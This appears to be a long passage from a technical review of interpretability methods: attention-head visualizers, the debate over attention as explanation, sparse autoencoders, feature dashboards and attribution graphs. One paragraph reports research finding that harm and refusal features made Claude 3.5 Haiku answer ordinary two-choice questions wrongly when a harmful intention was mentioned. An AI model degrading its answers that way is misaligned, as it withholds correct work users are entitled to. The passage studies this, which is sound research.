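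A query should lie close to the keys it gives the most weight. The squared distance between a query and a key is

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q · k,

so if all the keys had the same length, the nearest key would always have the largest dot product. Real keys vary in length, and the queries often form a separate cloud far from the keys. Yeh and colleagues therefore make two adjustments before the projection, neither of which changes any attention weight.

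The first adds the same vector u to every key. Since q · (k + u) = q · k + q · u, every score in a row rises by the same amount, c = (q · u)/√d. The softmax then has a factor of exp(c) above and below the line, which cancels:

exp(sⱼ + c) / Σₘ exp(sₘ + c) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ).

In the example, adding (1, 1, 0, 0) to every key raises the scores for "bark" from 2, 1 and 0 to 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 but leaves the weights at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores for "often" rise by only 0.5, and its weights don't change either, because the softmax handles each row separately. The tool uses such a shift to move the center of the keys onto the center of the queries.

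The second adjustment multiplies every query by a constant and divides every key by it, which leaves their dot products unchanged. If queries have length 1 and keys have length 9, a constant of 3 gives both a length of 3. This mattered most for GPT-2, whose queries were on average 4.59 units shorter than its keys, so they could appear as a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys. The tool chooses the constant that gives the strongest correlation between distance and dot product, with extra weight on close pairs.

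After these steps, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have larger dot products. For two versions of ViT, a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens, the correlations were −0.873 and −0.884. These figures appear to describe the vectors before projection, which adds its own errors. The map also mixes 200 sentences, but a query can attend only to keys from its own sentence, so many neighbors on the map never interact.

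Yeh and colleagues noticed that several BERT heads in layer 3 formed spirals. Coloring the points by position in the sentence showed that word order ran along the spiral, and the lines for individual sentences confirmed that each token in these heads mostly attended to the next one. In heads where queries and keys overlapped, tokens attended to themselves and to other copies of the same word. The shapes were much the same for different kinds of text, except that when the input was a pair of sentences to compare, some later heads formed layered bands and put the most weight on the start, middle and end of the text.

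To test particular ideas about ViT, the researchers made artificial images. One head grouped gray patches by brightness, another grouped colored patches by hue, and a third grouped striped patterns by frequency and angle. In the first two layers, some heads attended to the nearest patch to the left, right, above or below. Similar heads in the next two layers attended to whole rows or columns.

The tool also showed that in many GPT-2 heads, most of the attention went to the first token, whatever it was. In one ViT head, every patch attended only to itself. The researchers then compared that head's query and key matrices directly and found a correlation of 0.94, so the two were largely redundant. This is their best-supported finding because the check doesn't depend on a projection.

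The evaluation consisted of interviews. Five machine-learning researchers described their needs before the tool existed, and two of them later commented on it, along with two new experts. These four valued the overview of all the heads, but one doubted the spirals and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The four had already seen the developers' own findings when they commented, and the developers did not measure whether people using the tool reached correct conclusions.

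### HeadVis

HeadVis, which Anthropic published in May 2026, also shows a head's behavior over a large dataset, but it lets the user trace a single attention weight back to what produced it. The user starts from a scatterplot in which each point is a head and chooses what the axes measure. The options include entropy, which is high when a head spreads its weight over many tokens, and an induction score, according to the documentation of the released code, *headvis*. Induction heads help the model continue repeated text. When "A B" has appeared and "A" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "B", which makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

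Selecting a head shows example texts, grouped into tenths by the strength of its attention, from strongest to weakest. Another view applies PCA to the head's queries, keys and outputs. If the points form separate clusters, the head may do several unrelated things.

The last step breaks a score down into contributions from pairs of features, which are units from a separately trained network that researchers hope each stand for one concept. If the activation at token i is roughly a sum of features f₁, f₂, … and the activation at token j is roughly a sum of features g₁, g₂, …, then the score is roughly the sum of (fₐW_Q) · (g_bW_K)/√d over all pairs, because it multiplies a query by a key. The tool lists the pairs that contribute most, and a similar calculation breaks down what the head passes on.

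In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tried this on four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5. The first handles rhyme. In a poem, it attended from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The leading query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the leading key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. But it matched by sound, and the induction score counts only literal repeats, so a user who ranks heads by that score could miss it.

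The second head was already known to help track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On ordinary text, it also linked the parts of long words and of years, which the model splits into tokens (1776 becomes "1" and "776"). PCA separated the three behaviors cleanly. However, the displays did not show that the head responds strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986, which the researchers found by trying each year in turn.

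The third head shows most clearly why narrow tests can mislead. Earlier work had found that it selects the right answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in the general dataset were multiple-choice questions. It also played a part in classifying sentiment and in dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant to what came next. PCA showed one continuous cloud, which left it unclear whether this was one behavior or many. The feature for "correct answer" was a better clue, because the head's key matrix placed it close to other features for relevant content, although these were nearly unrelated before that step. Luger and colleagues think the head probably does one general thing, but they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

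The fourth head seemed to link places with people. New sentences suggested that it linked mismatched pairs, since "Madrid" attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. The researchers then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

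In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian nonprofit to the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08. With 51 other African countries in its place, the median weight was 0.27, well above 0.08 but less than a third of the original, so a mismatch between countries cannot fully explain the original weight. An ordinary heatmap would have shown the strong link between "Ivory" and "a" but not the information about Zambia at that position.

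The evidence is detailed but covers four heads, which the tool's developers chose and interpreted themselves. The tool examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it can miss rules that depend on competition between tokens, such as attending to B only when A is absent. The public version includes the interface and demonstrations, but users must write much of the code that runs their own model and supply a trained set of features for the last step.

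### The 2019 exchange

AttentionViz and HeadVis are mainly for studying what attention heads do. A stronger, disputed claim is that the brightest words in a heatmap explain a particular prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this claim in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. In these models, a single attention layer then weighs the words before the prediction.

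"Attention is not Explanation" includes an attention map of a negative movie review in which "waste" is the brightest word. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for a very different set of attention weights that gave the same prediction. The new weights highlighted "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01, which means almost certainly negative. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

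Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which indicates how sensitive the prediction is to the word, and the change in the prediction when the word is removed. For movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For posts about hockey or baseball, it was between 0.07 and 0.21. The correlations rose to about 0.68 and 0.77 when a simpler encoder processed each word separately. They were probably lower with the recurrent network because it had already mixed information from neighboring words into each word's vector, so a weight on that vector isn't a weight on that word alone. Transformers have the same problem because they mix information between positions in every layer.

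Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found these correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text. An average movie review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it is easy to find other weights that keep the output the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

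"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One test made all the weights equal. This barely hurt performance on two news datasets (the F1 score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those datasets are of little use for settling the question. For diabetes diagnoses from hospital notes, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights normally vary. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes.

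They made the original attack fairer by training whole models to match the first model's predictions with different attention weights. The models succeeded, although their attention weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. Finally, they gave each set of attention weights to a simple network that processes words without context, and measured how well it performed.

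| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a different network, so they were not arbitrary. The alternative weights helped much less, except for anemia, where a few telltale words probably decide most cases. But the test measures whether the weights mark informative words in general. A model could give informative words high weights and still base a given prediction on something else.

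Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether the reader wants a plausible explanation, which convinces people, or a faithful one, which matches what the model computed. Despite the two papers' opposing titles, they agree with Jain and Wallace that alternative attention weights exist and should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

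### Large weights, small contributions

Attention weights can mislead even about a single head, because each weight multiplies a value vector and those vectors differ in length. In the earlier example, "often" gives a weight of 0.73 to "Dogs" and 0.27 to itself. Suppose the value vector of "Dogs" has length 0.5 after multiplication by W_O, and that of "often" has length 3. The contributions then have lengths 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.37 and 0.27 × 3 = 0.81, so "Dogs" contributes less than half as much as "often", even though its cell in the attention map is darker.

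In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier heatmaps had shown surprisingly large weights on the separator token, which only marks the end of a passage. The separator's vectors were short, and the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so the two largely canceled. The results support the idea that an attention head puts its weight on a separator when it has little to add. Common words also had short vectors, although their weights were not consistently smaller.

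In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths of the contributions matched source words to target words more cleanly than the attention weights did. A heatmap of contribution lengths is therefore a better default. It still has limits, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not use what the head adds.

Other researchers tried to follow information through the whole model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that treats attention as flow through a network of layers. The method's results agree better with gradients and with the effects of removing tokens than raw attention weights do. Combining attention with gradients also usually works better than using attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a more basic objection, that it is unclear why anyone needs attention to be faithful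 when other measures of importance already exist.

### Attention in current language models

The early experiments mostly used classifiers, so their results may not apply to models that generate text. Recent studies of generative models have produced mixed results. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) examines questions in which a user states a false belief and asks the model whether the user holds that belief. In all ten models tested, attention to the false claim was higher when the model answered wrongly. The difference was significant in nine of them, even after adjusting for the claim's length.

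*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) finds that when a model is told not to use a certain word, the word's mention in the instruction receives nearly the same average attention weight whether the model uses the word anyway (0.011) or complies (0.012). These averages are taken over heads and layers, so they could hide differences in a few decisive heads. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of inserted text. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behavior, while another that received less attention did. That comparison used only 36 cases and one layer.

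None of these results establishes a cause. A model might answer wrongly because it attended to the false claim, or the same underlying error might cause both the attention and the wrong answer.

### Settling a particular case

Attention weights are an exact record of one step in the model's calculation. They can support a claim about a head, such as that it usually draws on the previous token, and they can help researchers choose which tokens or heads to investigate. To show that a token or head affected the answer, a researcher has to change it and run the model again.

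The simplest way to check a claim about a word or sentence is to remove or replace that text. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) tests its highlighted sentences by deleting those with the highest attention and checking whether the predictions change. The result is more convincing if deleting other sentences of similar length has less effect. This check can show that a sentence mattered, but not which attention head used it.

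To test a claim about a head, a researcher can set the head's output to zero. This also alters the queries and keys in later layers, so other heads may start attending to different tokens. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a variant that avoids this by recording all the attention weights in a normal run and reusing them while the head is switched off. A large difference between the results of the two methods would mean that the head mattered partly because it affected where other heads attend. In that study, the two methods gave similar results.

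To test a claim about one attention link, a researcher should block only that link and confirm that the change took effect before looking for a change in behavior. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) does this by first verifying that 16 to 24 percent of the attention has moved. If the model's answer stays the same, the link was not necessary, but the token may still have mattered, because the same information can arrive through another head.

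Running such tests for every part of an input is slow, but attention can help predict their results. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) trains an estimator for a model that reasons about images. For each region of an image, the estimator takes the average attention in every head (1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads) and predicts the effect of blocking that region. It learns from real tests how much weight to give each head, which someone reading a heatmap would have to guess.

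Researchers can also test why an attention head assigns a particular weight. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers. It answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1 percent when the prompt also stated a harmful intention. Features for harm and refusal had lowered the attention that certain heads gave to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent, which is strong evidence that the feature contributed to the errors. Researchers could measure how much of its effect passes through attention by suppressing it again while holding the attention weights at their values from before the suppression, then checking whether the errors return.

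## Features, dashboards and circuit graphs

The refusal feature that Anthropic's researchers suppressed is part of a separately trained network, not part of Claude. Interpretability researchers turned to such networks because a model's own neurons often seemed impossible to interpret. Many of the best-known visualizations of a model's internals now show features, but the reason for using them is disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons make sense as they are.

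### Why a neuron can look incoherent

Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the MLP's hidden units. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs that seem unrelated. A well-known example in InceptionV1, an older image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

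A neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts because the model's concepts don't line up with its neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents a car as (0.7, 0.7) and a cat as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds to both, but the two directions are at right angles, so anyone who knew them could separate cars from cats perfectly. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

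Superposition means that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In a plane, the directions for three concepts can't all be perpendicular, but they can be 120 degrees apart. A later layer can read the strength of a concept by taking the dot product with its direction. If only one concept, say a car, is present at strength 1, the readings are 1 for the car and −0.5 for each of the other two, and discarding negative values gives the right answer. If a cat is also present at strength 1, the car and the cat each read 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works best when few concepts are active at once. This is plausible for text, since most sentences involve only a few of the possible topics. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

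### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does use superposition, its neurons are the wrong units to look at, and researchers have to find the directions first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to do this. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, give its two steps as

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z, and f usually sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. The decoder multiplies each feature by a learned direction and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. In a common version, training minimizes

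‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features or using them strongly. Suppose λ is 1, each feature's direction has length 1, and the activation contains one concept at strength 3. The loss is (3 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 2.5, so the SAE understates the concept's strength. For a faint concept at strength 0.4, the best value of z is 0, so the SAE leaves the concept out. Some SAEs limit the number of active features directly, which avoids the understatement but still drops any features beyond the limit.

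ConceptViz uses 26 SAEs, one for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each SAE takes the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer updates in turn, and converts its 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features. The 26 SAEs have about 426,000 features in total.

Neither term of the loss measures whether a feature is meaningful. Researchers hope that sparsity will also produce features that match recognizable concepts, but the usual scores don't establish that the model learned those concepts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs can get similar scores on a trained transformer and on one with random parameters.

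The reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing x with x̂ at a single layer usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but replied that the right curve for converting between performance and computing power is hard to find. Newer SAEs may lose less, but every display built on an SAE omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

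### Reading a feature dashboard

Nobody names the features during training, so a user has to work out what each one represents. Neuronpedia, an online reference for model internals, gives each feature a page called a dashboard. Its main parts are examples that activate the feature, a histogram of activation strengths, the output tokens the feature affects and a short written explanation.

Neuronpedia found the examples for Gemma-2-2B by running the model on 36,864 128-token pieces of text and recording every feature's activation on every token. The page shows some of these texts, with darker shading on tokens where the feature was more active. This is direct evidence that the feature responds to those tokens, but only within a sample of about 4.7 million tokens. A concept that comes up once in ten million tokens would probably be absent from the sample.

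The shading can also mislead readers about what a feature does. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature that helps the model output "capital" and is active on the word where the model prepares to do so. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", that word was "is", so the shading alone suggests a feature for the verb. In other sentences the feature was active on "the" and "as", and the only thing these words had in common was that "capital" came next.

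The histogram shows how often the feature is active at each strength, which helps a reader judge how typical the examples are. If a feature is active on 20,000 tokens, the twenty strongest are only 0.1% of them. Neuronpedia therefore also provides examples with weaker activations, which are often about something related but different. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. The histogram cannot show whether such cases belong to the same concept, or whether the activations are strong enough to affect the model's output.

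For the output tokens, the program compares the feature's decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. It then lists the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers the most. This list would have been a good clue to the "capital" feature, but it covers only the direct effect at one position and leaves out what later layers do with the feature.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such local views miss for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In the lowest layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time. Dashboards for neurons and features rely on the same kinds of evidence, so they probably have the same problem with features in the middle of a model.

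GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations on the pages that ConceptViz uses, based on the strongest examples. The explanations are useful for search, but they miss anything absent from those examples and can add errors, so they are best treated as guesses to test on new text.

### ConceptViz

A dashboard helps users interpret a given feature, but many users start with a concept and want to know whether the model has a feature for it. ConceptViz, which Li and colleagues presented at IEEE VIS 2025, supports this search with six linked views.

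The user types a concept. Li and colleagues give the example of "interest", which could mean a charge on a loan, a hobby or attention. The system suggests more precise wordings and shows how each one changes the results. It also displays how closely the query matches the SAE at each of the 26 layers, so the user doesn't have to try them all. After the user picks a layer, a map places features with similar meanings near one another and highlights the region that matches the query. Since features have no names, a search by meaning has to rely on their descriptions, and a badly described feature will be hard to find. The map is also a projection of the kind discussed earlier, so its gaps and distances are unreliable.

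Clicking on a feature shows examples that activate it. The user can then test it on new sentences. For example, a feature for the financial sense of "interest" should respond to "The bank raised its interest rate" and to a sentence about borrowing costs that never uses the word, but not to "She has an interest in birds". If the feature fails, the system recommends others with similar activation patterns.

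In the last view, the user changes the feature and watches the model's output. This is called steering, and it is usually done by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. If the model starts to write about loans, the feature can at least influence the output. But a strong push in almost any direction will change the text somehow, so the user should also steer a few unrelated features by the same amount for comparison.

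Li and colleagues evaluated the system through two usage scenarios and a user study, and concluded that it makes finding and validating concepts more efficient. This conclusion is about the workflow, and a faster search is useful only if the features it finds pass tests like those above.

### How an attribution graph is made

A dashboard describes one feature over many texts, while an attribution graph shows how multiple features together produced one output. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for making these graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025.

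The program first replaces each MLP with a transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it imitates a step of the computation. Similar features often appear in several layers and would fill the graph with duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this duplication by letting a feature contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers as well as its own. On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, transcoders built with CLT-Forge explained about 70 to 80 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs.

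Next, the program runs the model on a single prompt and freezes the attention weights and other nonlinear steps at the values they took. The rest of the calculation is then linear, so the contributions to each feature simply add up. The weight of the link from one feature to another is

a = f J g,

where f is the vector the first feature writes, g is the vector the second feature uses to read its input, and J is a matrix that describes how a change at the first location reaches the second. If an active "Texas" feature raises the input of a "say Austin" feature by 2, the link between them has a weight of 2. For another prompt, the same link may have a different weight or none at all.

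The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last word of the prompt, but because attention is frozen, it can't show why an attention head moved it there. HeadVis was built for this kind of question.

The full graph is too large to read. Birardi and Paulo report 600 to 5,000 features for a short factual prompt to Gemma-2-2B. The program ranks the features by their influence on the output and keeps the strongest until they account for a chosen share, or threshold, of the total influence. A lower threshold makes the graph easier to read but leaves out more of the computation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports graphs with about 585 features at a threshold of 0.7 and 40 to 80 at 0.4.

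Finally, a researcher reads the dashboards of the remaining features and merges those that seem to play the same role into supernodes, each drawn as one box. This can take one to two hours per graph.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Gemma-2-2B assigns "Austin" a probability of 0.30. The model might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it might compute the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital.

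The graph supports the two-step account. Its boxes include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", with the prompt at the bottom and the answer at the top. Researchers have found much the same structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. However, the human-annotated version on Neuronpedia groups only 21 features into five supernodes, and those features carry 30 percent of the influence from the prompt to the output. The graph may therefore show the main path correctly but omit most of the influence.

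Researchers test it by intervening in the model. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 two-step questions about capitals, in which the unstated intermediate step was a state for half the questions and a country for the other half. When they switched off the supernode for that step, the probability of the correct answer fell. Doubling the supernode's activation raised the probability, even on questions the model had originally got wrong. This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on the intermediate step.

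Birardi and Paulo tested whether they could change the answer to Austin on prompts about cities in the other 49 states. They suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for the Dallas prompt. This worked for 40 of the 49 states with supernodes from their automatic method, and for 38 with the human supernodes for Dallas. Random sets of features, matched for number and layer, never succeeded. Features chosen only for their large influence on the output succeeded at most six times, so the labels identified something more specific than influence.

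This experiment is weaker evidence for the two-step route than its success rate suggests. For each pair of states, the program tried seven combinations of features for the city, the state and the capital, and counted a success if any of them worked. One of the seven used only the features for the capital, which could push the model toward "Austin" without any reasoning about Texas. The default setting amplified features to 20 times their original strength, and the program searched for a better setting if that failed. The random sets got the same search, which makes the comparison fair, but a model with features amplified this strongly may not behave as it normally does.

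### Automating the supernodes

Studying a graph by hand takes an hour or two, so researchers can cover only a few prompts. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 automate the grouping, each using different evidence.

Probe prompting, the method Birardi and Paulo used above, compares a feature's behavior across similar sentences. For each original prompt, a language model writes four or five others with the same form but different contents, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles. It may respond to one particular word, to a family of related words, or diffusely to a relationship, or it may help the model produce an output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can see and change the threshold that placed a feature in a group.

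On the Dallas graph, this method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, which together carried 53 percent of the influence from prompt to output, compared with 30 percent for the human version. The method worked less well on some other subjects. When Birardi and Paulo swapped entities as before, the answer changed to the intended one in 72.8 percent of 2,450 pairs of states and 77.8 percent of pairs about authors, but in only 41.7 percent of pairs about company founders and 18.9 percent of pairs about painters. With random features, the swap succeeded in at most 7.6 percent.

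ADAG instead asks what each unit does in the graph. For every prompt, it records how much each input token contributed to the unit's activation and how much the unit contributed to the score of each likely answer. It then compares two units on both counts. If a is the similarity of their inputs and b the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

2ab / (a + b).

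Two units with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.45, lower than their ordinary average of 0.6. If they push the answer in opposite directions, they score 0 no matter how similar their inputs are. This keeps units whose effects would cancel in separate supernodes. In a test with 16 groups, 0.1 percent of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4 percent for a standard clustering method. The researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

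One language model then describes each group, and another uses the description to predict how the group will behave. Arora and colleagues compared model-written and human-written descriptions of eight groups from the capitals task by measuring how well the resulting predictions correlated with the groups' actual behavior.

| What the description had to predict | Human descriptions | Machine descriptions |
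|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens drive the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| How the group affects the answer | 0.648 | 0.812 |

Some failures don't show up in the averages. For the input side of "say Austin", the machine's description scored 0.437 and the human's 0.665. The program also writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the best score, which probably gives it an advantage. In a more practical test, using a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice, ADAG found groups of neurons that researchers could use to steer the behavior.

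Patel and colleagues tried the simplest approach, letting a language model sort the features by their descriptions. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five activating examples and the output tokens the feature affects. Given the original prompt and the 50 most influential features, it proposes named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups that aren't useful. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a dense one.

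Two tests compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs. In the first, a language model reads a description of a supernode and has to pick which of ten described features belongs to it. In the second, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the supernode.

| Supernodes made by | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
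| Program, 50 strongest features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Program, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | not stated |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The program leads in the feature test partly because it groups features by their descriptions, and the test checks whether those descriptions match. A person may have grouped two features for a reason their descriptions don't mention, such as their place in the graph. People and the program did equally well on the text test, which depends less on the descriptions.

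On the 100 questions about capitals, the program found a supernode for the missing state or country 97 times. A person checked the other three and found that the program had overlooked the relevant features in two, and that none remained after pruning in the third. These results are good, but the task was easy because everybody knew beforehand what the missing link should be.

Patel and colleagues therefore also tried an open-ended search. They made and annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which would have taken a person at least 1,000 hours. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers examined the top ten, two of which seemed interesting. In one, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Many of the active features were about rivers, although the prompt never mentions water. When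 the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which they take as a sign of planning. The river features may instead have simply helped the model choose "Fork", since "North Fork" is usually the name of a river. An intervention could distinguish the two explanations. In the other graph, the prompt ended with "won the Academy Award for Best", and separate supernodes represented several award categories.

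Nobody knows how many of the other 990 graphs would have interested a person. The sorting program also ignores the layer and position of each feature and the links between features. When Patel and colleagues gave it arithmetic questions, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. People still have to notice when a neat group mixes two roles, follow surprising links back through the graph, and decide which intervention would prove an interpretation wrong. To do this, they need to see the individual features behind each supernode, because a graph that shows only finished labels hides the evidence for those labels.

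### Whether the second network is necessary

This work began with the belief that individual neurons mix too many unrelated things to be interpretable, which Cammarata helped to establish. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and data the same. In the last layer, where he and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons, he now rates 99 to 100 percent as easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

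For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". By this estimate, about 90 percent of poles have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to neighboring cases. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

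Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A chain of small steps can also connect almost any two ideas, so a determined reader could find a unifying story for a neuron that really is a mixture. Following the neuron through training, as he does, is a better check than looking at the finished list of examples.

Another way to check a description of a neuron is to test whether it predicts the neuron's activity. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tests descriptions that AI agents wrote for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A judge that read only the description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the alternatives were random texts, which are much easier to reject than near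 misses. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

The essay attracted a lot of attention. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on MIT Technology Review coverage, includes three critical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' internals, and he thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas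 about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, neurons could be readable and the SAEs behind ConceptViz still useful, since those SAEs work on the residual stream.

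Attribution graphs already work with either features or neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, which is why ADAG builds its graphs from neurons. Patel and colleagues also reran their 100 questions with neurons. An important advantage of a neuron graph is that it leaves the model's own forward calculation intact and doesn't depend on a second network's reconstruction. Its link weights are still approximations, because the method freezes attention and other nonlinear steps to compute them.

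But readable neurons would not make the graphs small. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In each of the four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire had left untouched the expert that processes every token in the Qwen model they tested. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under the Goodfire rule, instead of 7.8 percent.

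These counts are consistent with the claim that a single neuron usually has one function. But even someone who could understand every neuron at a glance would have hundreds of thousands to examine for each token a large model processes, and would need pruning and supernodes as much as before.

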